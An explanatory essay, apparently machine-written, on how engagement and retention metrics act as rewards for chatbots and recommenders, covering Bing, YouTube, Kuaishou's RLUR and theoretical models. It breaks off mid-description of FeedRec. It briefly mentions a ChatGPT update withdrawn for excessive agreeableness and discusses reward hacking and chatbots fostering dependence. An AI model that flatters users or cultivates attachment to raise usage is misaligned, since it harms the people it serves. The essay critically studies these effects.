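# Engagement and retention metrics as rewards, and what they distort

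## What companies measure over a user's history

Engagement metrics measure how much people use a digital product, such as how many messages they send, how long they stay, and on how many days they come back. Companies use these metrics to train and judge chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks which videos, posts or products each person sees), and to choose which version to release. The metrics then work as rewards, because development favors versions that raise them. Greater use is good for users if the product is serving them better, but they may instead have come to depend on it.

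A response-level reward scores a single answer or recommendation, using a signal such as a click, a thumbs-up or a contractor's judgement that one answer beats another. A history-level reward is based on everything a person did with the system over days or months. Some effects appear only over this longer period. A chatbot may answer all of a student's homework questions correctly and get a perfect score each time, yet the student may still be unable to solve a problem alone in the exam. Conversely, an answer that irritates someone today by pointing out a flaw in their business plan can save them a year of work.

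A company could in principle build a history-level reward from exam results, health or income, but usage data dominate because they are much easier to get. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which fluent contractors rank tens of thousands of responses per system. The researchers instead took 50 million partial conversations, with labels already attached, from the logs of their employer, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The logs also record the length of every conversation, whereas Chai asks for a star rating on only 5% of responses and not everyone answers.

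Usage is also tied to revenue, though how closely depends on what the company sells. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer and more frequent visits are worth money. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), and OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had sped up ad sales inside the product. Under a flat subscription, however, the company earns money from renewals, and each extra message adds to its computing costs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mainly charges customers by how much they use, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. This ties revenue to usage most directly, although businesses that pay by use have reason to cut waste.

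### Four measures and a worked example

Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per session. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of sessions and $|C|$ is the number of user messages in session $C$, then

$$\mathrm{MCL} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|.$$

Companies define the end of a session by convention. Microsoft's search engine Bing ended one after 30 minutes without activity, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

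Day-X retention is the share of new users who are active on the Xth day after their first use:

$$R_X = \frac{\text{number of users active on day } X}{\text{number of users who started}}.$$

The other two measures come from Meta, where Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used them to evaluate chatbots that play characters. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user is active. With $n$ users, $T$ periods, and $Y_{i,d}$ equal to 1 if user $i$ was active in period $d$ and 0 otherwise,

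$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d=1}^{T} Y_{i,d}\right).$$

Engagement depth is the average amount of usage among people who used the product at all. If $S_i$ is user $i$'s total usage, in messages for instance, and $A_i$ is 1 when that total is above zero and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

Suppose four people first open a chatbot on the same day, and the company tracks their use for the following week. Each person has one conversation on each day they use the chatbot.

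| User | Days active | Messages per conversation | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 to 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Ben | 1 and 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Carla | 1 to 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Dev | none | – | 0 |

The 14 conversations contain 210 messages, so mean conversation length is 15. Breadth is 14 active days out of a possible 28, or 50%. Depth is 210 messages divided by three active users, or 70. Day-7 retention is 25%, because only Ana was there on day 7. (Carla counts as lost, despite five days of use. With thousands of users such accidents mostly average out.)

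Suppose a new version drives Ben away after the first day. Breadth falls to 43%. Depth rises from 70 to 100, and mean conversation length from 15 to almost 17, because the lightest user has dropped out of both averages. A company that looked only at depth would record a 43% gain even though it had lost a customer. This is a good reason to report both depth and breadth, as Nie and colleagues do.

Retention takes the longest of these to measure. Irvine and colleagues write that it is often the measure commercial operators most want to raise, typically at day 30, but that it is difficult and expensive to obtain. To get one figure, the company has to keep a version running for thirty days, with the same users on the same chatbot throughout. Much of what companies do in practice is meant to avoid that wait.

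### How a metric becomes a reward

The most direct way to optimise for retention is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Here the actions are recommendations, and the system receives a reward if and when the user comes back. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names RLUR as representative of this work, a method designed to handle feedback that is delayed, uncertain and biased. Because of the delay, a user may see hundreds of recommendations before the visit that earns the reward, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the user's return. The approach therefore suits products that people open often, because the reward comes sooner.

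A second approach replaces the slow metric with a quick one. The company trains a reward model to predict a signal that is available at once, then uses the predictions to train or filter the chatbot. Chai's signals included whether the user sent another message. Meta relied mainly on annotators' preferences and less on predicted user reactions. Nie and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that breadth and depth are not differentiable, meaning that nobody can calculate which small change to the model's parameters would raise them. They conclude that direct optimisation is impossible, which is too strong as a general claim because reinforcement learning does not require a differentiable reward. But it does require a great many trials, and a week-long test on live users provides very few.

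The substitution also replaces breadth and depth, which measure a person's use over a week, with a reward model that scores one reply at a time. The company is assuming that replies that prompt another message also keep the user through the next month, but the training doesn't test this assumption.

The remaining route is the A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Here the metric may play no part in training. The company picks what Kohavi and colleagues call an Overall Evaluation Criterion, runs the test, and releases the version that scores higher. Doing this repeatedly also optimises the product for the metric. Ten releases that each raise a metric by 2% compound to a rise of about 22%, whatever caused each increase. The tests also influence what gets released more than the designers' intentions do, because most ideas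 fail them. At Microsoft, only a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve.

A bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more on the advertisements, which now looked relevant by comparison. Both metrics were among the company's top-level goals, and Kohavi and colleagues observe that anyone who took them at face value would deliberately make the search engine worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward goes up but the thing it was meant to stand for does not. Nobody at Bing intended this result, and no learning algorithm was optimizing the metrics, but the company could have made its search engine worse just by using them to decide what to release.

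### Dependence and trustworthiness

Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that replaces abilities or relationships they would want to keep. Researchers could measure the first kind by asking people how much they want to use a product next month and comparing that with their actual use. Repeatedly exceeding the intended amount is a sign of dependence in people who are trying to cut down, but heavy use that matches the intention is not. To measure the second kind, researchers could give some applicants access immediately and others after three months. At the end of the wait, they would test what both groups can do unaided and how much time they spend with other people. They would also need to ask participants whether they mind any loss, since many people don't mind losing a skill such as long division.

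A system is trustworthy if relying on it is justified. To measure this, one could sample occasions when users acted on the system's output, have qualified people check that output against independent evidence, and count how often acting on it was right. A fuller measure would include how often the system warned of its own likely errors. Trust, by contrast, is a feeling or habit in the user, which surveys can detect. Flattery can raise trust while making a system less trustworthy. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable.

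People can become dependent on a trustworthy product. A driver can lose the ability to find the way across town because the navigation system is nearly always right, and may or may not regret it. Usage figures alone would not show that the driver had lost this ability or how accurate the directions were.

### Four users

Four hypothetical people try the same chatbot in the same week. A bookkeeper uses it to reconcile accounts, finishes sooner with fewer mistakes, and keeps using it. A tenant asks for help with a letter about an unreturned deposit, gets the money back, and no longer needs the chatbot. A widower starts talking to it at night. A month later he sleeps less and feels no better, but he still opens it every evening, out of habit or because he has grown attached to it. A student gets wrong answers to chemistry questions and stops using it.

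On day 30 the bookkeeper and the widower are active and the tenant and the student are gone, so retention is 50%. The chatbot also helped half of these people, but the two figures match only by coincidence. Retention counts the widower as a success, though the chatbot didn't help him, and misses the help it gave the tenant, so the two errors cancel.

They stop cancelling out once the company tries to raise retention. Correcting the chemistry would keep the student and raise retention to 75%, but so would giving the tenant half a letter today and the rest next month. Helping the widower spend his evenings elsewhere would lower retention to 25%. An A/B test that compared these changes on retention alone would rate correcting the chemistry and splitting the letter equally, and would reject helping the widower.

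OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time or clicks. It adds that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. For a general assistant, this is a fair answer to the tenant's case, since he will have another letter to write some day and a monthly count gives him time to need one. It works less well for a single-purpose product, which people stop using once it has succeeded. The tenant's case also doesn't involve weakness of will, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) likewise finds that engagement and benefit can diverge without impulsive behaviour.

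Measuring over a longer window doesn't change the result for the widower, who returns daily, weekly and monthly. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people came back out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. How much this matters in practice depends on how many users are like him, which can't be determined by counting return visits.

### The case for retention

Retention is still better evidence that a product serves people than most usage counts are, because people usually stop using what does not serve them. A click takes a second, and people click before they know what they will get, so a misleading headline is enough to win one. Someone who returns a week later knows what they got last time and has had a week of other things to do instead.

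Kohavi and colleagues reached a similar view after the Bing bug. They split monthly queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users. Queries per session should fall if people find their answers quickly, though a fall can also mean that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user as the factor to raise, on the reasoning that satisfied users return more often. This reasoning is strongest for search engines, because a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival in seconds.

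Zou and colleagues studied what they call tolerance, in which someone opens a recommended item, realises they do not want it, and carries on for a while anyway. A click counter records this as interest. When a video platform with millions of users stopped treating tolerance as ordinary interest in training, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. The effect is small, but it is consistent with the argument that wasted time, which the old labels had counted in a recommendation's favour, made users less likely to return.

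Theorists have built the same idea into models. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of engagement falls whenever the benefit from recommendations drops below a natural rate of decay, and if it stays there the user eventually leaves. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, go further and try to separate useful visits from impulsive ones by their timing. In their model every past session, at time $t'$, adds to the rate $\lambda(t)$ at which a user arrives at a later time $t$:

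$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha^{1}_{t'}\beta^{1}e^{-\beta^{1}(t-t')} + \alpha^{2}_{t'}\beta^{2}e^{-\beta^{2}(t-t')}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate of visits. The $\alpha^1$ term is the pull of a merely moreish session, and the $\alpha^2$ term is the pull of a useful one. Each $\alpha$ is the average number of further visits the session directly triggers, and each $\beta$ sets how fast the pull fades. The key assumption is that $\beta^1$ is larger than $\beta^2$, so the pull of a moreish session fades faster than that of a useful one.

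For illustration, let $\beta^1$ be 1 per day and $\beta^2$ be 0.05 per day. The share of triggered visits that come more than a week later is $e^{-7\beta}$, which is about 0.1% for the moreish session and 70% for the useful one. Late returns would then almost all result from usefulness, which is a reason to measure retention at day 30 and not the next morning. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, visit records are enough to distinguish the two components. In their experiments, recommendations based on estimated usefulness served users much better than those based on engagement.

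However, those experiments used synthetic data, and the model leaves out long-term addiction, in which a person's use of the platform may no longer reflect their experience of it. The widower's attachment is a problem for the method even if it isn't an addiction. The model distinguishes impulse from usefulness by how fast each fades, so it would count an attachment that lasts for months as usefulness.

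## A model of users who want one thing and do another

Agarwal and colleagues took their distinction between moreish and useful sessions from a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The paper compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. A host who went by the guest's behaviour would refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone moves it out of reach.

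The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy and has no interest in advertising money. But it can see only what users do, so it takes a longer session as a sign that they like what they are getting. Economists call this inference revealed preference, meaning that what people choose shows what they want. The model describes what happens when the inference is wrong.

### Two systems

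A user goes through a stream of items, such as videos or posts, one at a time. Two sides of the same person determine when the session ends. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities matter:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
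- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of these is worth $\bar v - W$ after subtracting the cost in time. Once the interest has gone, further items have no value to system 2, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, at a cost of $W$ each. If $L$ is the expected length of a session and $U$ its expected net utility,

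$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

A user who expects $U$ to be negative stays away, in which case length and utility are both zero.

Suppose that $q$ is 0.9, so the user wants 10 items on average, and that each item is worth 2 and takes time worth 1.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items wanted | Items beyond that | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
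| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 0 (a visit would last 29) | 0 (a visit would bring −9) |

Each unwanted item lengthens the session by one item and lowers its utility by one. The longest session the user will still show up for therefore has zero utility to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the platform changes only how moreish its content is. A team that moved from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.9$ through a series of A/B tests would see session length rise 73% while the user lost almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Raising $p$ slightly further would make the user quit altogether. This fits the familiar case of one of the heaviest users announcing that they are deleting their account.

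The team could not have spotted the problem from session length, because better content also lengthens sessions. If nothing is moreish and $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the user wants and watches 20 items and gains 20. At $p = 10/11$ the user also watches 20 items but gains nothing.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that grabs people is often more enjoyable on reflection too. If the average value of an item is $2 + p$ rather than a constant 2, utility rises from 10 at $p = 0$ to a peak of about 14.7 at $p \approx 0.68$, where sessions last about 12 items. Up to that point, a company that pursues longer sessions also benefits its users. Engagement peaks later, at $p \approx 0.95$, where sessions last 29.5 items and utility is zero.

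### When session length is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available, it must be more moreish, or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, or both.

Splitting the tenant's letter over two months is one example of lower value per item. Two series of videos on fixing a bicycle give another. Neither series is moreish, and the time cost is still 1 per video. The first has two videos worth 5 each, for a net gain of 8, and the second has ten videos worth 1.5 each, for a net gain of 5. Ranking by session length would favour the second series, even though the user gains less from it. A platform can also serve people badly because it hasn't learned what they like. If it shows newcomers only what is popular, someone with unusual tastes may watch it for lack of anything better,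 and the platform would count them as satisfied.

If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement does little damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest moreishness of any available content, and let all average values lie within $\delta$ of some $v_0$. Then

$$U_{\text{engaging}} \;\ge\; U_{\text{best}} - 2\delta L_{\text{best}} - \frac{\varepsilon (v_0 + \delta)}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

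With $v_0 = 2$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a best session of 10 items, the user loses at most about 2.1 out of roughly 10. Nearly all of that comes from the differences in value, which add up over the session. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, the last term alone is 18.9, which is more than the session was worth, so the guarantee is useless.

Companies don't observe any of these quantities directly, but they could look for signs of them by comparing versions of the product to see whether a change that lengthens sessions also raises satisfaction. Surveying people after their sessions to see whether those who stayed longer are happier is less useful and can mislead. In the example with $p = 0.5$, a session that lasts one item is worth 1 on average and a session that lasts twenty is worth 17.5, since most long sessions are long because the user wanted more. Yet raising $p$ to lengthen sessions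 would still make users worse off.

How users respond to break reminders is also evidence about a platform's content. The model treats a break as an item that has little value, doesn't appeal to impulse and doesn't satisfy the user's interest. Suppose that a break takes as long as an item and fills one slot in ten. At $p = 0.9$, breaks shorten the average session from 19 to about 15 and raise utility from 1 to 4.6. At $p = 0.5$, they lower utility from 9 to about 8, because they mostly interrupt people who were happy with the session. If a company introduces breaks and users leave straight after them, this suggests that the content was holding those users through impulse.

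*Learning to Suggest Breaks* models users who lose interest when they consume content for a long time, and then visit less often. If people do behave like that, even a company that cares only about engagement over many months has a reason to interrupt a long session.

### What a return visit shows

The user in the table still returns when $p = 0.9$. The session is worth 1 to them, but the same ten items without the overshoot would have been worth 10. Their return shows that the product is worth more to them than the alternative, but not how much more.

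Even this generously assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth, including the time they will waste. Someone who believes every evening that they will stop after ten items expects a gain of 10, and opens the app even at $p = 0.95$, where they lose 9. Experience should eventually correct the mistake, though people can be slow to learn such things about themselves.

However, return visits are more informative than session length when users differ in what else they could be doing. For example, three people might see the same content as before but value the time one item takes at 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

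| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who visit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Session length of those who visit | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| Items watched by all three together | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Net utility of all three together | 27 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Session length rises throughout. Total usage also rises at first, because the two users who remain more than make up for the one who left. Only the number of visitors falls at every step, as utility does. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise recommend looking at how many people want to use a platform, and they treat long sessions among a shrinking group as a sign of junk food. People with the most valuable alternatives leave first, so the last to remain is the person with the least else to do.

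Agarwal and colleagues find this account of visiting too crude, because in it the user either comes or doesn't. In their own model, the rate of visits can rise and fall, and the pull of a useful session lasts longer than that of a tempting one. In their simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness alone achieved the highest utility possible. Recommending by a blend of usefulness and impulse lost almost half of that utility when a user's impulsive tastes ran even slightly against their considered ones.

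This is a much better defence of return visits than the bare claim that satisfied customers come back. It applies to the timing of visits over a long period, not to a count of daily users. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could raise that count by serving enough moreish content to pull people back each day.

The method needs the two kinds of pull, impulse and usefulness, to fade at clearly different speeds. When the researchers set the speeds equal, the errors in estimating a user's tastes were very high. The errors shrank as the gap widened and levelled off once impulse faded about four times as fast as usefulness. This experiment simulated 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. One person opening an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A company could use fewer sessions and accept larger errors. It could also pool data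 from similar users, as the researchers suggest, but it would need to know which users are similar.

The proof also requires that what users see does not depend on when they visited before. Many products break this condition on purpose, for example by saving their best material for users who have been away for a week.

### Habit

That the slower-fading pull is usefulness is an assumption, and habit is the main reason to doubt it.

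Some habits would do the method little harm. If a person opens an app every morning whatever happened the day before, the model would assign those visits mostly to its base rate $\mu$, which plays no part in choosing recommendations. A habit that each session strengthens is a more serious problem. The widower's attachment to his chatbot may be such a habit. The method would count it as usefulness, and a system trained this way would then select the conversations that most strengthen his attachment. Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They expect return visits to indicate usefulness on average, and cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together. Even if this is true on average across millions of users, it can be false for those who are attached to a chatbot.

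The two-system model doesn't cover habit, since its users never change. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness lacks some of the properties of addiction. Formal models of addictive substances, for which they cite Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), also include how past consumption changes what a person will get from consuming or abstaining in future.

Extending the worked example shows why the value of abstaining matters so much. Suppose the user has a free evening with time for 30 items, and $p$ is 0.9. They watch 19 items, of which the 10 they wanted are worth 2 each. They spend the remaining time, enough for 11 items, on other things worth 1 per item's worth of time. The evening is worth 20 + 11 = 31. Without the app it would have been worth 30, so the visit gains them 1.

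Now suppose that a year of such evenings has made the user's alternatives worse. Friends have stopped calling, and the same stretch of time away from the app is worth only 0.5. An evening that includes the app is now worth 20 + 5.5 = 25.5, and one without it would be worth 15. The visit gains the user 10.5, ten times as much as before, although they are worse off than if they had never installed the app.

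This user will return very reliably, and given their situation, returning is the right choice. The calculation treats each evening's choice as a true preference, so the user need not be impulsive or mistaken about anything. Measuring retention over a longer period makes the problem worse, because the alternatives have had more time to deteriorate. This is also dependence as defined earlier, provided that the user would have wanted to keep those friends. Someone who foresaw the whole course and preferred it would have less reason to complain. The numbers are invented, and how often real products erode the alternatives is an empirical question. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that habit formation may play a major role in overconsumption of online content.

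### What the user would otherwise be doing

What a well-meaning platform should recommend also depends on the value of the alternative. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model which items people pick rather than how long they stay. Each option, on or off the platform, has an enrichment value and a temptation value. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, but benefits only from its enrichment. The following invented example gives enrichment a quarter of the weight and temptation three quarters.

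| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling on another app | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls elsewhere and gets nothing. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gets 4. If it adds the gossip as a second suggestion, the user picks the gossip and gets 1. An extra recommendation can do any amount of harm in this model, whereas in the standard theory it can't hurt because people can ignore it.

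Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform needn't plan ahead, even though users watch each item only once. It should recommend whichever item brings the most expected enrichment in the current round, accounting for the chance that the user turns it down for something off the platform. They assume that the platform knows each item's two values, each user's weights, and the alternatives a user might have, but not which of those alternatives is available at the moment.

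In simulations where the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending whatever people would click on did better than recommending the most enriching items, because it kept users away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, as for a student studying for an exam, clickable recommendations mostly did harm. The best policy in that case was to recommend something dull enough that the student would go back to studying.

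The proposed method outperformed the alternatives in these simulations and in a test on MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings. The ratings were real, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and later choices with their own model, so the test shows little about how people would respond. The more robust point is that the same click can be good or bad for a user depending on what it displaced, and usage logs don't contain that information. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking users in brief surveys.

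### The revealed-preference objection

A defender of usage metrics can object that all these models let researchers overrule people's choices. A user who watched nineteen videos chose to continue each time. Expressing regret takes little effort by comparison, and people may tell a survey that they should have gone to bed because it sounds respectable. The defender can therefore ask why the planner in that user should count and the person enjoying the videos should not.

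Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the actual ones. This choice matters a lot because it gives every item past the wanted ten a value of zero. If the idle pleasure from such an item counts and is worth 0.5, the session at $p = 0.9$ is worth 5.5 instead of 1. If the pleasure is worth 1, as much as the alternative, longer sessions do no harm. The model can't be used to determine which of these figures is right.

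People's choices conflict with one another, so respecting choice doesn't settle the matter. Someone might set a half-hour limit on Sunday and override it on Monday. Revealed preference offers no rule for deciding which choice better reflects what they want, and a company that counts only minutes favors Monday's choice without giving a reason. A choice made in advance, with the whole evening in view, seems better evidence of what a person wants than one made in the second before the next video starts. But people can also misjudge in advance what they will want, as when they set an alarm for a five o'clock run.

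If more and more users switch on break reminders while a company is optimising for engagement, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the gains are coming at users' expense. A believer in revealed preference has little ground to reject that inference, because it relies on what people do. Anwar and colleagues cite scholars who call continued reliance on revealed preferences "indefensible". This is too sweeping, since session length is a good guide where content is barely moreish and similar in value. A company that relies on session length should be able to show that its content meets both conditions.

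## YouTube and Kuaishou: from watch time to return visits

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by clicks to ranking them by watch time, the minutes people spend watching. It made the change for suggested videos in March and for search in October. Until then, views and likes had largely determined where a video appeared in search results, according to Tubefilter (2012).

YouTube gave its reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post that Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August of that year. Ranking by clicks had favoured videos that attracted clicks, for instance with a suggestive preview image, over videos that people went on to watch. A later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes a tennis fan searching for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one promising title after another and keeps finding people in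 their bedrooms talking about the match, but a system that counts clicks records each one as a success.

Rewarding watch time instead of views corrects for misleading previews. Suppose that 100 people see a misleading preview and 100 see an honest one. Ten click on the misleading one and watch for 15 seconds each, while four click on the honest one and watch for six minutes each. The misleading video gets more views, but only 2.5 minutes of total watch time, compared with 24 minutes for the honest one. When YouTube switched to watch time, views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss.

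In a post to video makers, YouTube said it was optimising for how much a video added to a whole viewing session, so a video also earned credit for what people watched afterwards. The company took more watching as a sign of happier viewers, but in the two-system model that inference fails when content is moreish. YouTube also noted in the post that more watching brings in more revenue, and that it had "a lot of growing to do" while households still watched several hours of television a day.

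The later post says that "not all watchtime is equal". Its author, who spent over a decade building the recommender, admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Because most viewings go unrated, the company trains a model to predict the missing ratings and tests it on real ratings held out of training. This test measures how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer surveys, but those who ignore them may differ. Each rating also covers only one video, so someone who watches twenty good videos until two in the morning could give each of them five stars and still regret staying up.

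YouTube doesn't treat satisfaction as sufficient either. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and information the company relies on human evaluators and demotes what they judge misleading. It also demoted tabloid-style videos, and watch time rose by 0.5% over the next two and a half months. Apparently, a ranking built partly on watch time had been recommending videos that reduced watch time. This may be because such videos keep people watching that day but make them less likely to come back, an effect that doesn't show up in data from a single session.

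### Training on the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trains its recommender on when users come back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) present the method, called RLUR, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. More than 400 million people use the app each day, for over two hours each, according to *SWIM* (2026), which describes a newer part of Kuaishou's ranking system.

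A session starts when the user opens the app. Each time the app requests more videos, RLUR receives a description of the situation, called the state. This covers the user's age, gender and location, their history, including reactions to the last three batches of videos, and the features of the candidates. RLUR then chooses an action, which is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4. Other models have already predicted how the user will respond to each candidate, for example how long they will watch and whether they will like it, comment or follow its creator. The weights determine how much each prediction counts. If $x_{jk}$ is the $k$th prediction for video $j$ and $a_k$ is its weight, the video's score is

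$$f(a, x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} a_k x_{jk},$$

and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores.

RLUR thus chooses videos only indirectly, by setting the weights on their scores. Suppose video A scores 0.9 for watch time and 0.1 for follows, and video B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If watch time has weight 2 and follows have weight 1, A ranks higher, with 1.9 to B's 1.6. If the weights are swapped, B ranks higher, with 1.7 to A's 1.1. RLUR tries to learn which weights bring a given user back soonest.

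The reward depends on the returning time $T(s_i)$, the gap between the last request of session $i$ and the first request of the next session. RLUR tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T(s_i), \qquad \gamma = 0.95.$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes each later gap count slightly less than the one before. Cai and colleagues apply it once per session rather than once per request, because applying it at every request would leave very little of the reward for the early requests in a long session. In a session of 50 requests, the first would receive only about 8% of it.

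Even so, RLUR's horizon is fairly short. A gap twenty sessions from now has 36% of the weight of the current one, and someone who opens the app five times a day reaches that point in four days. Harm that takes months to appear would barely affect the reward.

### Uncertainty, bias and delay

People return, or fail to, for many reasons unrelated to what they watched. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *AURO*, found that the chance of a user returning to a short-video app the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. To reduce this noise, RLUR compares each gap with a prediction. A separate model estimates the probability $P$ that the user will return within a threshold $T_\beta$, chosen so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. Since the gap is at least $T_\beta$ with probability $1-P$, the average gap must be at least $(1-P)T_\beta$. RLUR uses this lower bound as its prediction, and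 the normalised reward is

$$r = \min\left\{\frac{T}{(1-P)\,T_\beta},\; 3\right\},$$

where lower is better.

Suppose the threshold is 10 hours and two users return after 5. The first had an 80% chance of returning within the threshold, so the predicted gap was 2 hours and the ratio of actual to predicted gap is 2.5, which is poor. The second had a 20% chance, so the predicted gap was 8 hours and the ratio is about 0.6, which is good. Capping the ratio at 3 stops a few very long absences from dominating training, but it also means that a day away counts the same as a month for the second user.

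Returning time is biased towards people who already use the app a lot, because they come back quickly whatever they see. Cai and colleagues train one policy for these very active users and another for the rest, so that the very active users' habits don't determine what everyone sees.

The reward is hard to learn from because it arrives hours or days after the recommendations that led to it. The researchers therefore also give RLUR an immediate reward, equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. To encourage exploration, they add a bonus for unfamiliar viewing histories. They measure unfamiliarity by training one neural network to imitate another whose parameters are random and fixed. The imitation is least accurate on histories the first network has rarely seen.

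Meanwhile the policy keeps changing, so a reward that arrives today may be for choices the current policy would no longer make. Cai and colleagues give such outdated examples less weight. AURO, a later system from some of the same researchers, also uses its own expected performance to try to detect when users' behaviour has shifted.

RLUR's final objective adds the return-time and immediate parts with a weight of 1 each, so RLUR still trains on watch time even though its stated purpose is retention. The two parts have different scales, so equal weights don't mean they matter equally.

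### What the live test found

Cai and colleagues randomly assigned Kuaishou users to either RLUR or an established method that searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. The differences between the two groups grew slowly for 80 days, then sharply, and levelled off around day 100.

| Measure | Gain over the older method |
|---|---|
| App openings | 0.450% |
| Daily active users | 0.2% |
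| Next-day retention | 0.053% |
| Day-7 retention | 0.063% |

These effects are small for any one person. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it one extra time about every six weeks. If 80% of users normally return the next day, about four more in 10,000 would do so. The effects still matter to Kuaishou, since 0.2% of its 400 million daily users is 800,000 people. Cai and colleagues write that even a 0.01% rise in retention is statistically significant on such platforms. In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, next-day retention rose from 58.7% to 61.8%, a relative gain roughly a hundred times the live one. That gap is a reason for caution about retention results that come only from simulations.

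Cai and colleagues treat shortening the gap between visits as equivalent to raising retention. But if someone who opens the app every evening starts opening it every hour, the gaps shrink while next-day retention stays the same. In the live test, app openings rose more than eight times as much as next-day retention. This suggests that RLUR mostly led people who would have returned anyway to open the app more often. Some of them may have done so because the videos were better, but a checking habit would produce the same figures.

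### FeedRec and the systems after RLUR

An earlier system, FeedRec, rewarded frequent checking even more strongly. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, designed it for endless feeds of products or posts while working with the online retailer JD.com. After each recommendation the reward is a weighted sum of clicks $m^c$, further scrolling $m^d$, and the inverse of the time $v$ until the next visit:

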